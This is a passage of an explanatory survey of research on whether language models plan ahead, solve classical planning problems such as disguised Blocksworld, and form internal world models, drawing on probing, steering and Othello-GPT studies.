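Before these criteria, much of the evidence came from probes. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models' internal activity at the end of a prompt, before the models had written anything. The probes predicted the length of the coming answer, the number of reasoning steps and which animal would appear in a story, all better than chance. When asked to estimate the length of their answers, the models did much worse than the probes. Dong and colleagues treat successful prediction as planning, although they say that whether these representations influence the output needs further investigation.

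Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on would pass such a test without needing a plan, because a probe could predict its output far in advance. They also repeated the animal experiment. Their probes worked well in some models, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in Llama-3 8B, a model from Meta. They then copied the internal activity from the end of one prompt into another whose story featured a different animal. If that activity held a plan, the second story should have switched to the first one's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change. This shows that the activity the probe read had little effect on which animal the model wrote. It doesn't show that the models had no plan, since this test could miss a plan spread over several tokens.

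For the rhyme experiments in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on three families of open models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Google's Gemma-3 and Meta's Llama-3. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the newline predicted the coming rhyme word well. On ordinary prose, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Anyone relying on probes would have concluded that all three models plan at the newline.

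Ma and Rui then ran each model on pairs of lines such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear". They copied the internal activity at one token from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the model's next line rhymed with "fear" instead of "fright".

| Model | Activity copied at the last word | Activity copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
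| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the newline. In every other model tested, the newline figure was 7% or less, although each percentage comes from only five pairs of lines. The high figures for the last word are much less informative, because copying the activity there is almost the same as changing the word itself, and an improvising model would also use that word to choose its rhyme.

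Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, small components that carry information from one token to another. The heads move the rhyme information from the last word to the newline about halfway through the network. But Ma and Rui counted any word with the new rhyme, so their result doesn't show that Gemma had already selected a particular word, as Haiku had with "rabbit".

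### Larger and smaller models

A simpler test of look-ahead uses the choice between "a" and "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model has to factor in "accountant" before writing it. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two sometimes wrote "an", and the largest did so in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

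The researchers found that features for "accountant" were active inside the models before the article. Switching these features off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying their activity by five made the models much better at it. Amplifying random features didn't help. The middle-sized models improved too, so they seem to have had a weaker version of the same mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen's second task addresses the objection that "an accountant" is a stock phrase that the model treats as a single unit. In this task, some dogs leave until one is left, and the model must choose the verb in "there is 1 dog" before it writes the number. "Is 1 dog" is not a stock phrase. Small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer in time to choose the right verb. Even larger models did badly on a third task, choosing "el" or "la" before a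 Spanish noun, and the researchers found few planning features for it.

When writing couplets, the Qwen-3 models mostly retrieve the rhyme sound near the end of the second line instead of preparing for it earlier. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. Features that mark the approaching line break triggered the retrieval of the rhyme sound from the first line. Amplifying those features early in the second line made the rhyme come more than two tokens too soon. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced a new rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, so those models meet the first condition. But the words in between led up to the new rhyme no better than the original words had, so the second condition was mostly not met.

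Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, the same carrot line as Haiku, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." None of the model's features met the researchers' criteria for planning. Features for sounds and for compulsion ("had to grab") combined at the last word, much as Anthropic had first expected of Haiku. On 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the researchers found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one of the 13, the model wrote a comma because it was going to sort a list by its second column. When the researchers suppressed the feature for that later step, the model closed the bracket instead.

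The same study compared this model with its base version, before post-training. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned in many cases, sometimes towards the wrong code, so the study concludes that post-training improves a planning ability that comes from pretraining. The base model may also have done worse on the planned tasks because they were harder.

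Maar and colleagues reach the most generous conclusion. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights and call this kind of planning universal. Their method, steering, adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity at one token. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the activity over many lines of each kind and computed

h′ = h + 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines).

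Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, which fits Ma and Rui's result. As with copied activity, steering at the last word could work simply because the model looks back at a different sound.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the second line led up to its rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word, then asking the model to finish what remained. In one example, the model saw only "And stood for years, enduring every", without the word "brick" that the missing word had to rhyme with. All 23 models still restored the right rhyme sound more often than chance. Lines written while a model was steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme almost as reliably.

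Preparation over the last few words would explain both this result and Hanna and Ameisen's, which seems to contradict it. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a word such as "night" that were active before the model wrote "in the night". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads carrying the rhyme mostly affected the output towards the end of the line. A short set-up phrase could make the last word easier to guess even if the model had improvised the rest of the line.

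The papers also disagree about how small a model can be and still choose its article in advance. Maar and colleagues found signs of this in every model, including those with a billion weights, but they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and their prompt included examples of both "a" and "an". The size at which look-ahead seems to appear therefore depends partly on the test. Larger models within a family usually do better, as Dong and colleagues also found with their probes. But size alone is not enough, since Llama-3.1-70B did not use the newline and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

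Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining does little to encourage models to plan ahead. If a model fails to predict "an", teacher forcing supplies it anyway, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, so it may encourage more planning. Their experiments don't test this.

### How far ahead?

Popular accounts made the rhyme result sound broader than it was. A blog post, *Does Claude 3.5 Haiku "Plan Ahead?"* (2025), quotes the researchers as saying that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". In the rabbit example, six words separate the newline from the planned word. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's "AI microscope" reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry*, presents a finding about some poems by one model as a description of how Claude writes poetry. Neither phrase reflects that Lindsey and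 colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems.

Later evidence supports short-range look-ahead in some models and on some tasks. Hanna and Ameisen report that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their 14-billion-parameter model. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for longer plans in models writing out their reasoning. Its probes became less accurate over the next eight tokens, especially on questions of fact. They detected planning further ahead only in tasks whose solution steps follow a regular pattern.

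*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested how many steps a model can plan without writing any of them down. Qwen 3-8B planned three and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 planned five, or seven when the prompt included worked examples. Two extra steps is a small gain for a far more capable model. The limit doesn't apply to plans that a reasoning model writes out.

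## Can language models solve planning problems?

A model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads to it is preparing a few words ahead. AI researchers have long used "planning" to mean the more demanding task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Early language models were very bad at this, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, concluded that they could not do it by themselves. By 2026, a language model was solving more competition-style problems than the programs that had won the field's international competition.

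### A problem with three blocks

Suppose block C sits on block A, and blocks A and B sit on a table. A hand can hold one block at a time. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A planning problem describes each state of this small world as a set of facts. At the start, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear (nothing is on top of them) and the hand is empty. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the action is possible, and effects, which are facts that it adds or deletes. Picking up B requires that B is on the table and clear and that the hand is empty. It deletes those three facts and adds the fact that the hand is holding B. In symbols, an action a is possible in a state s if pre(a) ⊆ s, and it leads to the state

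s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

which is the old set of facts without the deleted ones and with the new ones. A plan is valid if each action is possible when its turn comes and the final state contains every fact in the goal. This plan is valid:

1. Unstack C from A.
2. Put C on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C.
5. Pick up A.
6. Stack A on B.

The order of the steps matters. After step 2, the hand could put A on B, which would achieve half of the goal. But B can't move while A is on it, so the hand would have to take A off before putting B on C. Much of the difficulty of planning comes from goals that interfere with each other in this way.

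A validator is a program that checks a plan by simulating it. It starts with the initial facts, then tests each action's preconditions and updates the facts before moving on to the next action. If any action is impossible, the plan fails, however sensible it looks. A plan that began with "pick up A" would fail at once, because C is on A. After the last action, the validator checks whether the goal has been met.

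Planning researchers write such problems in a formal language called PDDL and solve them with programs called classical planners. These programs search through possible sequences of actions and use the estimated distance to the goal to decide what to try next.

### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Many early claims that language models could plan were based on everyday tasks such as organising a wedding. A model can assemble a plausible wedding plan from what people have written about weddings, and nobody carries out the plan to see whether it works. Kambhampati's group therefore built a stricter test, described in *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo et al., 2022). Its core is 600 block problems like the one above, each with three to five blocks. The prompt explains the rules in ordinary English, and a validator checks the answer.

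*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported how OpenAI's models did on 600 block problems. When the prompt included one solved example, GPT-3 solved 6, GPT-3.5 solved 37 and GPT-4 solved 206. GPT-4 solved 214 when the prompt showed it how to write out the state of the blocks before and after each action. On Logistics, a set of problems about delivering packages by truck and plane, GPT-4 solved 28 of 200. The researchers also gave 50 people one of the block problems each, and 39 of them produced a valid plan.

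GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 could have come from better planning or from better recall of similar problems. To find out which, Kambhampati (2024) explains in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, his group disguised the names in the block problems. In this "Mystery" version, "pick up" became "attack", "unstack" became "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty became "harmony". The rules stayed the same, so the disguised problem is exactly as easy for a classical planner as the original. Planning researchers had used this trick since 1998 to check that programs entered in their competition didn't depend on knowing the problem in advance.

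GPT-4 solved 210 of the ordinary problems without an example, but only 1 of the disguised ones. When the researchers used random strings of letters and digits instead of misleading words, it solved none. On the version with misleading words, it solved 26 when given one solved example and 54, or 9%, with the prompt for tracking the state. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the model's successes probably came from matching patterns, since reasoning should still work when the names change.

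The collapse alone doesn't quite establish this. "Attack" and "feast" bring in irrelevant associations, and the researchers didn't give the disguised version to people, some of whom would surely have done worse on it too. A later experiment makes the researchers' interpretation more convincing. They told GPT-4 which disguised word stood for which ordinary one, so that it could translate the problem, solve it and translate the answer back. It still solved only 10% of the disguised problems, compared with a third of the ordinary ones, so whatever let it solve the ordinary problems was of almost no use without the familiar words.

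### The claim that language models can't plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argued that large language models (LLMs) "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification", a broader conclusion than these scores alone could support. The paper gave test results, but also argued from how the models are designed. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. When asked whether a theorem follows from a set of premises, a model that must answer yes or no will therefore answer a very hard case as quickly as a trivial one. The paper concluded that the model can't be working the answer out and instead retrieves something that resembles an answer. It called language models "n-gram models on steroids", after an old kind of program that predicted each word from the few words before it.

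They also explained why other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. Planning requires knowing the available actions and what each one does, and then assembling those actions into a sequence that works. Language models have much of this knowledge, so they do well on tasks where the assembly is easy or where a person quietly fixes the mistakes. Valmeekam and colleagues had tested this by judging GPT-4's block plans under more forgiving rules. More plans passed when the validator ignored each action's preconditions and the facts it deletes, which removes the interference between goals, but about 39% still failed to reach the goal.

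Many people also hoped that a model could check and correct its own answers. Kambhampati's group tested this with graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points on a network must have different colours. GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Letting it criticise its own work lowered its score, because it rejected correct colourings it had already found.

The paper also proposes an "LLM-Modulo" system, in which the language model suggests a plan, a separate and reliable program checks it, and the model tries again with a list of the errors. Valmeekam and colleagues had given GPT-4 up to 15 rounds of such feedback on 50 block problems it had failed, and it solved 41. It also solved 35 of 50 failed Logistics problems, but only 5 of 50 disguised block problems.

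Kambhampati had made an even broader claim in the 2023 Communications of the ACM post *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*. According to the post's summary, nothing in the training or use of language models remotely suggests that they can do any principled reasoning. The claim is about how developers build these systems, so it also covers models that didn't yet exist.

### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Kambhampati's group tested it within a week and published the results as *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), where "LRM" stands for large reasoning model. On the ordinary block problems, o1-preview solved 97.8%, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It also solved 52.8% of the problems disguised with misleading words and 37.3% of those disguised with random strings.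 No earlier model had reached 5% on the problems with misleading words in the group's standard tests.

The group then made the problems harder. On 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved only 23.6%, mostly those needing fewer steps. It also had trouble recognising impossible goals. When the researchers altered 100 problems so that no plan could work, the model correctly declared the goal impossible in 27 cases but wrote a full plan in 54. When the problems used random names, it wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

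It was also expensive, costing about $42 per hundred problems, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

Valmeekam and colleagues called the result a "quantum improvement". They described earlier language models as "approximate retrievers" and said o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", a fundamentally different kind of system. The next month, their follow-up *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that o1-preview solved 94% of 200 Logistics problems and 52% of a newly disguised set. Because the disguise was new, the model is unlikely to have seen the disguised problems before.

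### Against the competition winners

PlanBench's original problems had become too easy to show how good reasoning models were. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), revised in May 2026 to include newer models, is the most thorough test since then. It uses eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with 45 new problems of each kind, 360 in all, generated so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The largest block problem had 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps.

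Each model received the problem in PDDL, along with a checklist of common mistakes and solved examples from two other kinds of problem. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't run a planner or write a program to search for the answer. VAL, a standard validator, checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three strong classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The best, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's category for finding any valid plan.

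Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 234. DecStar, which won another category, solved 227, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use for comparison, solved 204. GPT-5 solved 205, up from 20 for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released only four months earlier, and none for GPT-3.5.

| Kind of problem (45 of each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
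|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: stacking blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack: making and serving sandwiches | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile: robots painting floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic: running a lift | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers: exploring a planet | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban: pushing boxes | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner: collecting tools and tightening nuts | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
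| Transport: delivering packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini's narrow lead comes from two sets of problems, Childsnack and Spanner, where the same few actions repeat many times. Without those two, Scorpion Maidu would have led by 181 to 156. Gemini solved only about half as many Rovers problems as Scorpion Maidu, and it did clearly worse on Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. It also failed 9 lift problems, although all three classical planners solved every one. Overall, the best language model of early 2026 was about as good as the best planners on these problems, with different strengths.

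GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps for one lift problem. A system with a 1% chance of making an uncorrected error at each step would produce a valid plan that long about once in 35 million attempts. GPT-5's rate of uncorrected errors must have been far lower than that, so LeCun's argument about accumulating errors has little force for this model on this kind of problem.

Corrêa and colleagues also repeated the test that GPT-4 had failed, replacing every name with a random string. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 solved problems to none, as the retrieval explanation predicts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 157 to 93, and GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231, and its lower score was just three below Scorpion Maidu's.

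Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of disguised problem from their structure alone. It could tell, for example, that a problem about pushing things around a grid was Sokoban. It may then have used strategies it had learned in training, even though the particular problems were new. But this doesn't explain most of its success. On the four kinds it never recognised (Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers and Spanner), it solved 134 disguised problems, compared with 141 ordinary ones. Its total on the four it did recognise also fell by 7. If its success had depended mainly on recognition, its total should have fallen much more on the kinds it didn't recognise.

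The classical planners ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically needed seconds for the problems they solved. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning when the names were disguised, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. For someone who already has a problem written in PDDL, a classical planner is nearly always the better choice.

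The comparison also excluded optimal planning, which requires the shortest possible plan. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This method always works, but it can waste many moves when part of a tower is already in the right order. Corrêa and colleagues say that classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

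### Tests that still find weaknesses

*ACPBench Hard*, by Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) at IBM, seems to contradict this success. Its revised version, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, concludes that even leading models are still far from reasoning reliably about planning. The benchmark tests models on the smaller judgements that a classical planner makes during its search, rather than on producing whole plans. Its 1,040 questions cover judgements such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, and which actions could never become possible.

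The best of the 15 models overall was o1-preview. It scored 89% on predicting the effects of an action and 80% on choosing a next action that brings the goal closer. But it listed all the possible actions correctly only 44% of the time, and named an action that could never become possible in only 12% of cases. (Where every action was possible, the right answer was "None", which accounted for more than half of its correct answers.)

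Kokel and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5, so their results don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro can't plan. The newest models they tested were two downloadable models from OpenAI, and o1-preview dates from 2024. They limited most answers to 1,000 tokens, and those from OpenAI's downloadable models to 4,000, which are tight limits for models that work by writing out long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 5% on listing the possible actions, while DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model DeepSeek built it from, scored 21%. The most likely explanation is that R1 often ran out of tokens, though the published scores can't confirm this.

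The scoring was also strict, giving no credit to a list with one missing action. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would have risen from 44% to 57%. A classical planner needs a complete list because the missing action might be the only way to the goal. But someone solving a problem needs only one good action at a time, which is why people can solve block puzzles without listing every legal move. The o1-preview model was much better at finding one good action than at producing a complete list.

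Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, used the same questions to ask whether planning is a single ability. They borrowed a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ turns any number into a probability. Huang and colleagues compared this with versions that had several abilities. The one that best balanced accuracy against simplicity had two, and it multiplied them:

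P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Because the two abilities multiply, a model that is very weak in one can't make up for it with the other. The researchers interpret the first as working out whether an action is possible and what it changes, and the second as knowing which states can be reached and which facts must hold at some point on every route to the goal. Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning were much better at the first ability but no better at the second.

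To find the cause, Huang and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model a complete and correct list of the reachable states. Its score on questions about whether a fact could ever become true rose from 57% to 70%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, the score fell to 35%, mostly because the program described or explored the problem incorrectly. The model could use such a list but usually couldn't make one. The evidence is weaker for the other two kinds of question that depend on the same ability. With the complete list, one score rose only from 7% to 10%, and the other fell slightly.

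All the models in this study were openly available and had at most 27 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues say they left out systems such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and that larger models or different training might produce abilities their models lacked. Gemini's trouble with Sokoban is compatible with a remaining weakness in judging what can still be reached. But results from smaller models can't establish the limits of the largest ones, and the newest leading model in any of these studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is no longer among the strongest in late 2026.

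### Reasoning models as an exception

Kambhampati can accept nearly all of these results without giving up his original claim, because he distinguishes reasoning models from plain language models. GPT-4.1, a plain model, solved 20 of the 360 problems in 2025 and none of the disguised ones. GPT-5 solved 205, and Corrêa and colleagues think that its training for reasoning is the likely cause of the improvement. Jung, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Truly Plan?*, also found that reasoning models did better than others on 204 travel-planning tasks. So the evidence that plain models plan badly has held up well.

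The distinction was made before o1 succeeded. The 2024 paper that said language models can't plan appeared seven months before o1. According to a footnote in the paper, prompting a model to work in steps, or training it on step-by-step data, changes the nature of the original prompt or training. OpenAI then did something close to this. A reasoning model can write more tokens when a problem is harder, so the argument about fixed computation no longer applies to its final answer.

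It is much less clear that reasoning models aren't language models. OpenAI kept the details of o1 secret, so in 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues had to guess how it worked, and they thought its design might be new. The reasoning models with public designs, such as DeepSeek-R1, are ordinary transformers that write one token at a time and have had further training. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes them as "essentially just language models". If both sides stopped using the term "language model", they could agree that networks without this further training solve few hard planning problems and that some networks with it solve many. Most of the remaining disagreement over the exception is about whether to call the second group language models.

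*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from Kambhampati's group, objects to treating a model's written reasoning as a record of thought, and Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati calls this text "mumblings". He may be right that it often fails to reflect how the model reached its answer. But a validator checks only the plan, so this objection doesn't reduce the number of problems that Gemini solved.

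### The case for outside verifiers

The advice to pair language models with reliable checkers has held up better than the claim that these models can't plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 problems. Corrêa and colleagues identified these failures by running VAL on every answer, and they point out that a language model doesn't guarantee that its plan is valid or that it will find a plan when one exists. Valmeekam and colleagues had already shown that adding a verifier to o1 raised its score and guaranteed that any plan the combined system produced was correct. For a robot or a power network, that guarantee may matter more than solving a few extra problems.

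Plain models can also help by writing programs that plan. *GenePlan* (2026) used GPT-4o to write such programs and improve them over many generations. It scored a program on each problem by dividing the length or cost of the best known plan by that of the program's plan, with zero for an unsolved problem. The evolved programs averaged 0.91, close to Fast Downward's 0.93, while asking GPT-4o to reason its way to a plan directly gave 0.64. Meaningful names were still important, and without them GPT-4o had severe difficulty writing programs that worked. Kambhampati had recommended this division of labour, in which the model supplies ideas and other software does the search and the checking.

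External verification may help explain why reasoning models improved. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model couldn't improve by training on plans it had written and judged itself, but that plans approved by an external verifier would be good training material. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows a similar principle. Developers don't disclose whether they trained reasoning models on planning problems. But if the models learned to plan from checked answers in mathematics and code, much of the benefit of verification came during training, before anyone used the model, which the 2024 proposal did not foresee.

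### Was the claim refuted?

The measurements from 2022 to 2024 were right. GPT-4 did badly on small block problems, several ways of prompting it made little difference, and it did far worse when researchers changed the names in the problems. No later result shows that GPT-4 would have done well with a better prompt. "LLMs can't plan" was an accurate description of the models of that time, except that GPT-4 did solve a third of the easy problems.

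But Kambhampati and colleagues also presented the claim as a consequence of how language models work, and in that form it was wrong. Their argument implied that a network that writes one token at a time, without outside help, would not produce valid plans for hard and unfamiliar problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans for 245 such problems, without tools and in a single attempt. The group had used a test with disguised names to distinguish planning from retrieval, and results on that test are now evidence against retrieval as a general explanation.

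The claim that language models can't plan would be true, whatever their scores, if planning required a guarantee of correct plans. By that standard, people can't plan either, since 11 of the 50 volunteers got a simple block problem wrong.

The most important qualification in the 2024 paper, an exception for step-by-step training, was in a footnote. The title included neither that exception nor a date, so a reader who applied the title's claim to the reasoning models of 2026 would be wrong about what they can do.

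## Do language models form internal models of the world?

A language model that plans how to stack blocks, plays a board game or gives directions might keep a record of where things are in its internal activity, or it might rely only on learned associations. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) denied that a language model's text is grounded in "any model of the world". Some leading AI researchers think that these networks must contain one. Careful experiments support both sides, partly because the two sides mean different things by "world model".

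### From maps to simulators

In 1943, before AI existed as a field, the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and try out actions on it before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts this history and notes that researchers still disagree about what such a model must contain and how accurate it has to be.

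On a weak definition, a network has a world model if its internal activity carries information about some part of the world and the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner add that the relations between internal states should mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a road map mirror distances on the ground. Researchers can use probes to test whether the information is present and interventions to test whether the network uses it.

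Other definitions of a world model are much stricter. In her 2025 essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes human world models as compressed, able to run as simulations and faithful to cause and effect. For example, a driver who sees a woman on her phone at a crossing can predict what she will do next and what would change if the driver honked. Millière and Buckner distinguish two of these requirements. The first is coherence, meaning that the representation follows the rules of the whole domain and doesn't contradict itself. The second is that the system can run the model forward to compare possible futures before it acts.

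Mitchell also borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, who illustrates it with the solar system. A look-up table only stores answers to fixed questions. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, shows where they will be relative to each other tomorrow. A simulator that computes gravity can also predict how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were 5% heavier. Someone who says a language model has a world model could mean anything from the map to the simulator.

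Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes a strong version of the claim. Mitchell quotes him as saying that a network trained to predict the next word learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of the world and of people. Yann LeCun takes the opposite view. According to Quanta Magazine, he considers world models essential but thinks that AI needs an entirely new design to acquire them. He and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", however long the training lasts. This claim is about human-level intelligence, so a network could have a good model of a board game without contradicting it.

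### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on which player owns the surrounding discs, which keeps changing during the game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small eight-layer network on 20 million lists of legal but otherwise random Othello moves. Each token was the name of a square, so a game might begin "E3 D3 C5". The network had to learn to predict the next legal move from these lists alone, without being told that there was a board, that D3 and E3 are neighbours or that two players were taking turns.

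After training, the network's top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%.

The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal activity. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares, not much better than the 27% they misclassified in a network with random weights. More powerful probes, which were small neural networks, misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% in a network with random weights.

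To find out whether the network used this board, Li and colleagues edited it. Suppose there is a white disc on E6. They left the list of moves alone and adjusted the network's internal activity, x, in small steps until the probe read E6 as black:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x.

Here L measures how far the probe's reading is from the board the researchers want, and α sets the size of each step. After the edit, the network switched to moves that were legal on the edited board. If it had chosen its moves without using the board, the edit should have made no difference or only damaged the output. In 1,000 such tests, the network made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed. Its original predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors on the edited boards.

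In another 1,000 tests, the edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the network averaged 0.06 errors. It can't have memorized the right moves for those boards, because none of its training games reached them.

Mitchell was unconvinced at first. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she explains that a powerful probe might work out the board itself from a compressed copy of the move list, in which case its success would not show that the network represents the board. The edits make this less likely because they changed the network's own output. A follow-up experiment later changed her mind.

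*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) returned to linear probes but labelled each disc as belonging to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right more than 99% of the time, compared with only 75% for linear probes that used the labels "black" and "white". The network apparently uses one internal direction for "mine", and because the players alternate, that direction means black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe can't use it to identify black discs on every move.

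Editing the board also became much simpler, because the researchers only had to add a fixed vector to the activity in each layer to turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", much as others later did to steer rhymes. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the more complicated method. Mitchell reports that she and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed.

The network's internal board doesn't explain everything it does. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it completed the board. It may have a shortcut for late positions, where most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the internal board still changed the network's choices in the endgame, so it was also using the board.

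### Places and dates in larger models

The researchers' network, Othello-GPT, learned only from Othello games. Language models such as Meta's Llama learn from text about almost everything, and nobody can write down the complete state of the world that text describes. Researchers can still test whether a model represents particular facts, such as where places are.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed names of places to Llama-2 models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They recorded the internal activity at the last token of each name and trained a linear probe to turn it into a latitude and longitude. If each row of a matrix A holds the activity for one name, and the matching row of Y holds its true coordinates, the probe's weights are

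W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY,

and its predictions are AW. This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty, λ, that discourages the probe from fitting noise.

The researchers did this with places around the world, within the United States and within New York City. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), which builds on their work, reports that they compared linear and nonlinear probes and concluded that the models represent location linearly. *More than Correlation* (2023) found that linear probes could also predict the locations of major cities from the activity of two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

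Gurnee and Tegmark also collected the release dates of songs, books and films. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applied a newer kind of probe to 29,503 of these works, released between 1950 and 2020, and found that the release dates trace a curve in the activity of the smallest Llama-2 model.

These results put language models at the "map" level of Andreas's scale. Mitchell points out that much simpler systems, which only learn which words tend to occur together, also produce such maps. Texts that mention Lyon probably mention Marseille more often than Osaka, which is already some evidence of where Lyon is. A successful probe also doesn't show that a model uses its map to answer which of two cities is further north. Millière and Buckner regard Othello-GPT as a clear case of a world model in the weak sense, but say it is more controversial whether actual language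 models use structures that correspond to the real world.

### A board made of local rules

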